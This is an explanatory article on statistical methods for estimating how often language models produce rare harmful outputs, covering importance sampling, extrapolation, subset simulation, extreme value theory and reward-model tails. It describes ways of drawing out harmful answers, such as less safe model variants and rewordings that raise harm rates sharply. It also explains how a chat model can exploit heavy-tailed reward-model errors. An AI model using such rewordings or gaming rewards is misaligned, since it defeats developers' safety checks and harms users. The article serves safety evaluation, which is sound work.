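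Extreme value theory supports using the generalized Pareto distribution to model values above a high threshold, but its parameters are hard to estimate. In Ahn and colleagues' simulations, fitting the distribution took more samples than counting events when the event's probability was about one in a million or higher, even when the data followed that distribution. When the data followed a different heavy-tailed distribution, more than a billion samples were not enough to bring the estimate for a one-in-a-million event within 10% of the truth.

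Harm scores are often poorly suited to extrapolating from mild failures to severe ones. Yes/no labels don't record how severe a failure is, so they provide no trend to extrapolate. Graded scores help only if mild and severe failures belong to the same distribution, which isn't the case when a model has a separate failure mode. For example, a model may usually give slightly careless medical advice but very occasionally recommend a lethal dose. A smooth curve may fit thousands of the careless answers perfectly and still give no indication of how often the model will recommend a lethal dose.

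## How can the probability of a rare response be measured with fewer samples?

A tester who estimates an elicitation probability by counting failures needs about 100 of them for a relative standard error of 10%. If the probability is one in 10,000, that takes about a million responses to a single prompt. Researchers have tried three ways to reduce the number of responses needed. Importance sampling draws responses from a source that fails often, then corrects the estimate for the change of source. Extrapolation measures failure rates in less safe variants of the model and extends the trend to the original. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones.

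### Importance sampling

Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the total probability of the harmful responses:

p(x) = Σ P(y) h(y), summed over all possible responses y.

Now take a second model, which gives response y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

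p(x) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is the mean of [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y) over responses from the second model. The tester can therefore sample n responses from that model and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

The ratio w(y) is the response's weight, which is small when the second model gives the response much more often than the first does. Each term in the average has an expected value of p(x), so the estimate is unbiased for any n, as long as the second model can produce every harmful response that the first can. If Q(y) is zero for some of those responses, the sum omits their probability and the estimate is too low on average.

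The weights are easy to compute for language models. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the fragments of text that the model generates one at a time. A tester with access to both models can read these probabilities directly, but one who can only chat with the model usually can't.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time. It gives the instructions as a list in two responses per 100,000 and works them into a story in eight, so p(x) is one in 10,000. A less safe variant refuses half the time, gives the list 10% of the time and tells the story 40% of the time. For simplicity, the list and the story each count as a single response. The list has a weight of 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002, and the story has a weight of 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002. If 48 of 100 responses from the variant are harmful, the estimate is 48 × 0.0002/100, or 0.96 in 10,000.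 Its relative standard error is about 10%. Counting harmful responses from the original model would take a million samples to reach the same precision.

The saving is this large because the two weights are equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows why. The squared relative standard error is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

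where r is the share of the second model's responses that are harmful. D measures how far its mix of harmful responses differs from the original model's mix, and is zero when the two match. In the example r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the error with 100 responses is √(1/100), or 10%. A good source has to fail often, but it also has to fail in the same proportions as the original model.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied this technique to estimate how often a randomly drawn input would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. Importance sampling did best among the methods compared. Later work has tried to extend such estimates from single tokens toward harmful answers of several hundred words.

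### Ten thousand responses to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues began with brute-force sampling. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests from each of five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak. They counted a response as harmful if StrongREJECT's classifier scored it at least 0.75 out of 1.

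| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many tries, even a very accurate judge could produce false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. The actual judge did so for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo. If its error rate was similar for every model and request, it wrongly flagged at most about one safe response in 50,000, which is too few to explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. False alarms could explain a larger share of the figures for Olmo and Phi-4.

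Repeated sampling also reversed the ranking of two models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per request it answered more. Llama seems to have a small probability of answering harmfully on many requests, while Qwen's failures are concentrated on fewer. The reversal is in the number of requests that drew a harmful response, so it doesn't show which model fails more often on average.

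Angell and colleagues then tried to recover the elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. For each model, they made a family of less safe variants and used a tenth of the requests to choose the one they expected to give the steadiest estimates. Stronger changes made harmful responses more common but also moved the variant further from the original model, which made the weights more uneven. With 1,000 responses per request from the chosen variant, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 responses from the original model. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

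Importance sampling also worked on questions that don't ask for anything harmful. On 20 leading questions for flattery and 20 for made-up facts, it was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

These comparisons leave out every request for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no failure. The remaining reference values are often imprecise, because one failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The evidence that the estimates are accurate is therefore good at 1 in 1,000, weaker at 1 in 10,000 and absent far below that. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, and nothing in the study could confirm it.

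### The same request in other words

Using fewer samples per estimate made it practical to test many more prompts. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biological risks, which left 309. Rewording a request often changed the estimated elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous rewording.

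Taking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, so Angell and colleagues' check with ordinary sampling is more convincing. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to its most dangerous rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the rewordings with Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% with Phi-4. A precise elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording and can be a poor guide when another user words the same request differently.

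Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the riskiest of a set of new prompts. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the prediction and 70% to test it, and the predictions matched well. But each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost always puts some of them in the first part (the chance that it puts none there is about one in 7,500). The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of known requests. Testing it on new requests would have required keeping all the rewordings of some requests out of the first part.

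### Better sources of failures

A tester can also reweight inputs instead of responses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Five nines means an accuracy of 99.999%, or ten failures per million. The researchers took nine problem templates and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. A model failed a version if the majority of several answers was wrong.

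The failures clustered around particular values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues first draw versions with equal probability, then favour the values that appear in failures. After ten rounds, they reweight the results to estimate the failure rate over all versions.

In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template and a vote among 16 answers, this method gave the same precision as ordinary sampling with 156 times fewer runs. With a vote among four answers, the gain on the same template was only 6%, because more of the failures were random slips that didn't depend on the numbers in the problem. Even with the largest votes in the study, the method reduced the number of runs by less than a factor of ten for 12 of 17 combinations of model and template. It works well when a few inputs cause most of the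 failures, but a tester won't know in advance whether that is the case.

Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the second model for the purpose. Training rewards the model for moving towards the event, penalises it for drifting from the original, and requires no examples of the event. They tested the method on harmless events whose probabilities they could find independently, such as a particular word appearing in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. At each step, the model assigns the word a probability, even if it then chooses another. Adding these probabilities until the word appears gives an unbiased estimate from every continuation, including those in which the word never appears. This provided reliable reference values for events as rare as one in a billion.

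On average, the method used over 800 times less computing than counting for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, including the computing used for training. With 128 samples per estimate after training, about 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of 15 of the true value. For common events, training took more computing than it saved. To estimate the probability of a three-word sequence that occurred in 0.26% of continuations, the method used about 59 times as much computing as counting.

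These results come from GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, both far smaller than current leading models. A named word also gives the training a clear target. The savings were smaller when several words had to appear, and a behavior such as "gives dangerous advice" is harder to turn into a training signal than the presence of one or more named words.

### Extrapolating from less safe variants

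Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), mix a model's predictions for each token with those of a less safe variant. They measure the failure rate at several settings of the mixture, from α = 0 (the less safe variant) towards α = 1 (the original model). They found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They fit that line where failures are common enough to count, then extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's failure rate.

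For example, if the mixture fails 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, each step of 0.2 divides the rate by ten. Extrapolating two more steps, to α = 1, gives a rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Extrapolation also magnifies errors. If the true rate at α = 0.6 were 1.5% instead of 1%, the extrapolated rate would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³).

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They started with 200 harmful prompts and kept those that drew no harmful response in 100 tries. They then separated the prompts that drew at least one in 100,000 tries from those that drew none. The method distinguished the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses.

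The figure of 30 measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so it would be the same if every estimated probability were ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot some predictions next to the true rates but give no overall measure of how accurate the predictions are. They also report that extrapolation clearly beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew all its responses from one fixed variant. Angell and colleagues found that a carefully chosen variant gave lower errors.

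Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line, observed in one model, may not hold elsewhere. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a related method more strictly on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to write secure code. They counted a piece of code as a failure if it had a known kind of security flaw. They checked the code with a program instead of a language-model judge, which removes one source of doubt.

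ALE compares the model at an earlier and a later stage of this training and uses the difference to create variants that fail more often. It needs harmful or harmless labels at only one point on the line, because it also gets the slope from that point. Let p_α(y) be the probability of response y at setting α, and let P(α) be the failure rate, which is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing responses. Differentiating the sum and dividing by P(α) gives

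slope of ln P(α) = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × slope of ln p_α(y), summed over failing responses y.

The term in square brackets is the response's share of all failures. A random sample of failures already contains responses in these proportions, so the average of the responses' slopes estimates the slope of the failure rate. The tester can compute each response's slope from its token probabilities.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. With 1,024 labelled responses per measurement, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The method also generates unlabelled responses to decide where to measure, and these made up most of the sampling for short pieces of code. It therefore reduces labelling more than generation, so it helps most when people or expensive judges do the labelling.

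This is stronger evidence than a ranking score because it tests the probabilities themselves. But it covers only one base model and short programs, and every rate compared was high enough to produce at least five failures in a direct count.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Subset simulation comes from engineering, where Au and Beck introduced it in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities. It uses a series of events F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ, each contained in the one before, that ends with the rare event. The probability of the last one is

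P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ given that F₁ has happened. Four steps with a probability of one in ten make an event with a probability of one in 10,000, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra and colleagues use this method to find how often random prompts make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly. Both failures waste computing and can naturally be scored by degree. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would produce at least 6,000 tokens.

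They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that drew the longest responses, all of at least 492 tokens. They then made small random changes to these prompts. If a changed prompt still drew at least 492 tokens, they added it to the set and made the next change to it. Otherwise they counted the old prompt again. After 900 trials they again had 1,000 prompts, all drawing at least 492 tokens. The top tenth of these reached 1,022 tokens, and the top tenth of the next set, built from them in the same way, reached 2,243. In the last set, 233 of the 1,000 reached 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a random prompt draws at least 6,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000.

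The whole test took 3,700 prompts, whereas finding 100 such responses by ordinary sampling would have taken about 430,000. The 233 responses provide less information than 233 independent observations would, because many of their prompts descend from the same few ancestors.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models this way. The method needs only the responses, so it can be used on commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. With prompts from one common source, the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough without splitting. In the four cases they checked by ordinary sampling, the average of five runs agreed with the direct estimate.

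The probabilities apply only to the test's random prompts, which are strings of 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary, not requests written by users. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the small model with another, the estimated probability of repetition for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. They describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the failures would happen in use.

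For harmful responses, the main difficulty is finding the intermediate steps. Response length has obvious ones, since a response must reach 2,000 tokens before it can reach 6,000. Yang and colleagues give the contrasting example of an agent that deletes important data. It is easy to tell whether the deletion happened, but there is no obvious score for how close a harmless run came to it. A yes/no label provides no threshold short of the rare event itself.

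McAllister Dorman and colleagues, in *Rare event analysis of large language models* (2026), make small random changes to responses instead of prompts. They favour changes that raise a chosen score, then correct for that preference. Their experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories. Yang and colleagues tested this method on their word events, giving it 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but the weakness is plausible because a series of small changes may never reach a response very different from the starting point.

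### Failures that the source rarely produces

An estimate from any of these methods can look precise and still leave out the main way a model fails. Suppose the less safe variant in the earlier example gives the list 49.99% of the time and the story only 0.01% of the time. The list's weight falls to 0.00004 and the story's rises to 0.8. The estimate is still unbiased, but 99% of tests with 100 responses won't contain a story. Those tests will give an estimate of about two in 100,000, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 10%. In the remaining 1%, a single story makes the estimate about 80 times the true value.

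Under Yang and colleagues' formula, the true relative standard error is about 800%. The tester can't see this from the sample, because the missing responses are the ones with large weights. Collecting more data can make the apparent error more misleading for a while. With 1,000 responses, it shrinks to about 3%, even though 90% of tests still contain no story.

The results of Reichherzer and colleagues show the same thing happening in practice. They computed both an extrapolated and a reweighted estimate from each batch of labelled responses. They also checked what share of the failures in the direct count involved programs that had appeared among the failures of the less secure variant. These are four of their 12 results for longer pieces of code:

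| Failure rate by direct count | Share of failures the variant also produced | Extrapolated estimate ÷ count | Reweighted estimate ÷ count (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.020) |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) |
| 81 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 (0.81 to 1.37) |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, and the upper end of its interval was no higher than a fiftieth of the direct count. The variant had failed often, but in different ways from those in the direct count. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation when the variant produced nearly all the kinds of failure in the direct count. Extrapolation was more accurate in the first two rows because it needs only a trend that stays straight and doesn't need the same programs to appear.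 But its estimate was still eight times too low in the second row, and it was five times too high in the third.

A tester wouldn't know which row applied. Reichherzer and colleagues could compute the share in the second column only because they had already done the direct count, which takes many samples. Common checks on the weights don't help much. For example, testers often compute an effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate the rest. Yang and colleagues use it to guide training but warn that it can stay high while whole groups of failures are missing.

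The usual way of scoring these methods can also favour methods that miss failures. Yang and colleagues point out that the squared relative error of an estimate that is too low can never exceed 1, while that of an estimate ten times too high is 81. A method that always estimated zero would therefore have an error of 1 and could beat a method that is usually right. They instead measure error by the number of factors of ten between the estimate and the true probability, and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

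Subset simulation has a similar problem. It keeps only the highest-scoring prompts at each stage, so it can discard a kind of prompt that scores low but would cause a severe failure after a small change.

### What a tester can do about missing failures

One safeguard is to draw some of the sample from the original source. Kim and colleagues do this with 10% to 50% of their inputs. At 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate can't be much less precise than one made by counting failures among a tenth as many ordinary inputs. But if the learned source completely misses a kind of failure, the estimate for that kind is no more precise than such a count. In the story example, ten of the 100 responses would come from the original model, and those ten would almost certainly not include a response with a probability of eight in 100,000.

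Comparing two methods can expose some errors. In the first row of the table, the extrapolated estimate was 100 times the reweighted one, so a tester should distrust at least one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both methods can be wrong in the same direction. In the second row, the two estimates were within a factor of three, but both were far too low.

A third approach is to prove that the probability is at least a certain size, instead of estimating it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities leading to it. The search explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When the text on a branch is already harmful,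 the search stops there and adds the branch's whole probability to a running total, on the assumption that no later text can make the response harmless.

The total can never exceed the true elicitation probability, because it adds up the probabilities of only some of the harmful responses. If the search misses a kind of failure, the bound is lower than it could have been but still valid. Unlike an estimate from importance sampling, the bound can't be too high by chance, so it doesn't carry a 5% chance of error.

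Nazeri and colleagues ran the search on four prompts, limiting each run to 1,000 tokens. In most settings the search found a bound above zero, while ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response. The bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to about 10⁻⁶. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the proof covers whether those words appear, not whether the response would help anyone do harm.

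A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but a small one is no evidence that it is safe. For evidence of safety, the tester still needs clean results from the original model. In one experiment, the search established that the elicitation probability was at least four in ten million, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit from ordinary sampling was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. The upper limit was so high partly because 1,000 tokens covered only about 70 ordinary responses. A longer clean test would lower it roughly in inverse proportion to the number of responses, following the rule of three.

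## Can extreme value theory describe failures worse than any observed?

To apply extreme value theory, a tester fits a curve to the highest scores from an ordinary test and extends it to levels that no response has reached. This requires only the test scores, whereas importance sampling and related methods require some way to make severe failures happen more often.

Extreme value theory is classically used in flood defence. Engineers may have to build a sea wall that will last 100 years with only ten years of local sea-level records, so they must estimate levels higher than any on record. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, concedes that extending a model to unseen levels takes "a leap of faith", but argues that engineers have to extrapolate anyway and that the theory has no serious competitor. A company that has tested an AI model on 10,000 prompts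 and expects billions of queries is in a similar position.

### Two theorems about extremes

The first theorem concerns maxima. Let Mₙ be the highest of n independent severities from the same distribution. Mₙ tends to rise with n, so statisticians subtract a suitable number bₙ and divide by another, aₙ, to keep it in a stable range. If the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ then approaches a limit that is not just a single value, the limit must have this form, apart from a shift or a change of scale:

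H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), where 1 + ξx > 0.

The number ξ is the tail index. The limit is a Fréchet distribution if ξ is above zero and a Weibull distribution, which has an upper bound, if ξ is below zero. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. According to *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023), Richard von Mises found in 1923 that maxima from a bell curve approach the Gumbel form. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified all three forms in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943.

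The Gumbel form is easy to derive when the chance that severity exceeds x is e^(−x). The chance that all n severities are at or below ln n + x is then (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. The worst severity is therefore usually near ln n, which is about 7 for 1,000 responses and 14 for a million. Jones and colleagues use a Gumbel tail to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a large deployment.

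The second theorem concerns the amounts by which severities exceed a high threshold u. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published it in 1974 and James Pickands in 1975. As u rises towards the highest possible severity, the chance that an outcome above u exceeds it by more than y approaches the generalized Pareto form:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ changes with the threshold, but ξ doesn't.

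Both theorems hold under the same condition and with the same ξ. For large n, the chance that the maximum is at most x is about exp(−n × P(X > x)). By the first theorem, n × P(X > x) is therefore close to (1 + ξ(x − bₙ)/aₙ)^(−1/ξ) far out in the tail. Dividing this expression at x = u + y by its value at x = u gives the generalized Pareto formula, with σ = aₙ + ξ(u − bₙ). Pickands (1975) notes in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* that all common continuous distributions meet the condition.

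### Peaks over threshold

One method based on the first theorem is to record the highest sea level of each year and fit a curve to those maxima. This wastes data, because the second-highest level in a bad year may exceed the highest in a quiet one. The peaks-over-threshold method, based on the second theorem, uses every value above the threshold u.

The tester first chooses the threshold u. A low threshold keeps more data but includes values for which the theorem is a poor approximation, while a high one leaves too few values for a precise fit. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) gives the usual rule, which is to take the lowest threshold above which the estimates of ξ and σ − ξu stay roughly constant. The tester can also plot the average excess against the threshold, because this plot is a straight line wherever the generalized Pareto form holds.

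Next, the tester finds the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most likely, and checks that the fitted curve matches them. Coles warns that a model that describes the observed extremes badly has little hope of describing anything beyond them. If the curve fits, and N of the n scores exceed u, the chance of exceeding a higher level x is approximately

P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

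Setting this probability to 1 − β and solving for x gives the value at risk, VaR_β. As long as VaR_β is above u and ξ is below 1, the expected shortfall is

ES_β = VaR_β + (σ + ξ(VaR_β − u))/(1 − ξ).

*The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) applies these formulas to 2,167 Danish fire losses of more than a million kroner each from 1980 to 1990. A threshold of 10 million leaves 109 losses, and the fit gives ξ = 0.50, with a standard error of 0.14, and σ = 7.0 million. The 99% value at risk is 27.3 million, with a 95% interval from 23.3 to 33.1 million. The 99% expected shortfall is 58.2 million, but its interval runs from 41.6 to 154.7 million, because the shortfall depends much more on losses that the data barely cover.

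Extrapolating further makes the result even less certain. On the fitted curve, the chance that a fire costs more than 500 million kroner, nearly twice the largest loss in the data, is about one in 27,000. If σ stays the same, lowering ξ by one standard error changes that chance to about one in 170,000, and raising it by one standard error changes it to about one in 8,000.

The same thing happens with harm scores. Suppose 1% of scores exceed u, and σ = 1. The tester wants to know how often scores go 5 or 10 points above u.

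| ξ | Chance of exceeding u + 5 | Chance of exceeding u + 10 | Expected shortfall, 99% | Expected shortfall, 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | exactly 0 | exactly 0 | u + 0.8 | u + 3.3 |
| 0 | 6.7 in 100,000 | 4.5 in 10 million | u + 1.0 | u + 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 4.1 in 100,000 | u + 1.25 | u + 10.7 |

At ξ = −0.2, the curve has an upper limit σ/0.2 = 5 points above u. Raising ξ from 0 to 0.2 makes a score above u + 5 nearly five times as likely, and one above u + 10 about 90 times as likely. Expected shortfall at 99% hardly changes, because it depends mostly on scores just above u.

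A test with 10,000 responses would have about 100 scores above u. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.1 here if ξ is near zero. A 95% interval for ξ would then run from about −0.2 to 0.2 and cover all three rows of the table, before allowing for error in σ. So the chance of exceeding u + 5 could be anywhere from zero to about 3.1 in 10,000. If no response in the test scored above u + 5, the rule of three would give almost the same upper bound, 3 in 10,000, without fitting a curve. The curve is more useful at u + 10, where its highest estimate is 4.1 in 100,000 and the rule of three still gives 3 in 10,000. But the curve's estimate is correct only if the curve keeps its shape for 10 points beyond the threshold, and the test provides little or no evidence about most of that range.

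### Can the tail index tell language models apart?

Two models can have the same mean and expected shortfall but different tail indices, in which case one would be more dangerous at the most extreme levels of harm. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, looked for such a pair among four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that may lead to toxic text. The Detoxify classifier then scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

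Zhou fixed the rules before the full runs. A comparison of two models had to pass five checks:

- The 95% interval for the difference between their means lies within ±0.10.
- The 95% interval for the difference between their expected shortfalls at 90% lies within ±0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A statistical test of fit, the Anderson–Darling test, doesn't reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model.
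- Each model's ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

For pairs that passed all five, the two tail indices counted as different only if their 95% intervals didn't overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

Zhou also worked out how many scores above the threshold, or exceedances, such a comparison needs. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is about (1 + ξ)√(2/k), where k is the number of exceedances per model. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level, k must be at least 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ². The table gives the numbers for ξ near zero. The last column, for a threshold at the 99th percentile, follows from the same formula.

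| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts, threshold at 95th percentile | Prompts, threshold at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 320,400 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

These are minimums. Zhou's rule about overlapping intervals is stricter than the test behind the formula, so it needs more data.

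Three apparent discoveries failed the checks. One came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside Qwen. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the curves passed the test of fit, but each estimate rested on only 100 exceedances. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou suggests that a naive analyst would have published the pilot result, but the pilot estimates differed by only about one standard error, and their 95% intervals overlapped widely.

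The cap on Detoxify's scores created another false result. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four estimates of the tail index ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But a score with a maximum of 1 can't have a positive tail index. Most of the scores were tiny (Qwen's mean in the pilot was about 0.003), so the top 5% could differ from one another by large factors before they reached the cap, as losses in a heavy tail do. The test of fit rejected the curve for three of the four models.

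At the 99th percentile, the cap had the opposite effect. Mistral-Nemo's estimate fell to −1.01 because many of its scores were bunched just below 1. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a fictional murder threat, a football fan's complaint and an account of an argument on public transport. Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, all four curves now passed the test of fit, with estimates from −0.18 to −0.004.

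The last false result appeared after this correction. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks, and their tail indices differed by 0.139, with intervals that didn't overlap. No pair met both conditions at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile. Someone who had tried only the 97th would have reported a difference, but the result failed the fifth check because Qwen's estimate wasn't stable.

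Zhou concludes that the tail index provided no information beyond the mean and expected shortfall in this test. The false positives are good evidence that tail-index estimates are easy to get wrong. The evidence that the models' tails have the same shape is much weaker.

Only one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, had means and expected shortfalls close enough to compare. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 minimum in Zhou's criteria, and the intervals overlapped. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, these criteria detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Zhou therefore interprets the result as a failure to detect a large enough difference in one pair, not as proof that none exists.

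The study also broke its own rules in its headline comparison. It used the 99th percentile because all four curves fitted only at that threshold. This leaves about 300 exceedances from 30,000 prompts, below the minimum of 500, so every pair should have failed the third check. By Zhou's formula, 300 exceedances give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.23 or larger. The stability check also can't be run as written at that threshold, because it would need another threshold at the 101st percentile.

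The logit correction raises a more basic problem, because changing the scale changes the tail index ξ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ξ is −1 on the original scale and 0 on the logit scale. More generally, for any score with a maximum of 1 and a negative tail index, the tail index of the logit is exactly zero. Zhou describes the light tails on the logit scale as the true ones, but the transformation would produce a value near zero for a wide range of scores. Two models with different tail indices on the original scale could therefore have the same one after the correction. Neither scale measures how much harm the text would do, so neither index describes the tail of severity. Zhou claims only that the logit made the curve fit, not that it is the best transformation.

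Zhou's second scoring method used Qwen2.5-3B to measure how improbable each continuation was, which gave a score with no cap. The test of fit rejected the curve for every model at all three thresholds Zhou tried. The highest scores belonged to fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers, not to more extreme versions of ordinary text. Zhou hasn't yet found a real case in which the tail index separates two language models, so the five checks have been shown to reject false results but not to accept a true one outside a simulation.

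### The tails of reward models

Researchers had already measured tails of this kind for a different purpose. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score responses. Each score equals the response's true quality plus an error. To keep the chat model from exploiting these errors, developers penalise its KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average, over the chat model's responses, of the log-ratio of each response's new probability to its old one.

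Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. By heavy they mean a tail that dies away more slowly than any exponential curve. Their proof picks a very high reward t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean reward. The divergence is then roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t)/P(reward > t)].

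Suppose c = 10. If the original chance of a reward above t is t^(−3), the divergence is about 0.15 when t is 1,000 and 0.0003 when t is a million. If the chance is e^(−t), the divergence stays near 10 for both values of t. In the first case, the chat model can therefore gain the same average reward with almost no penalty by producing rarer and more extreme responses. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the model can earn a very high average reward while its responses are no better than before.

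Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which had heavier tails. For those scores, the Hill estimator, which estimates ξ from the logarithms of the largest values, gave about 0.20 in places but didn't stabilize.

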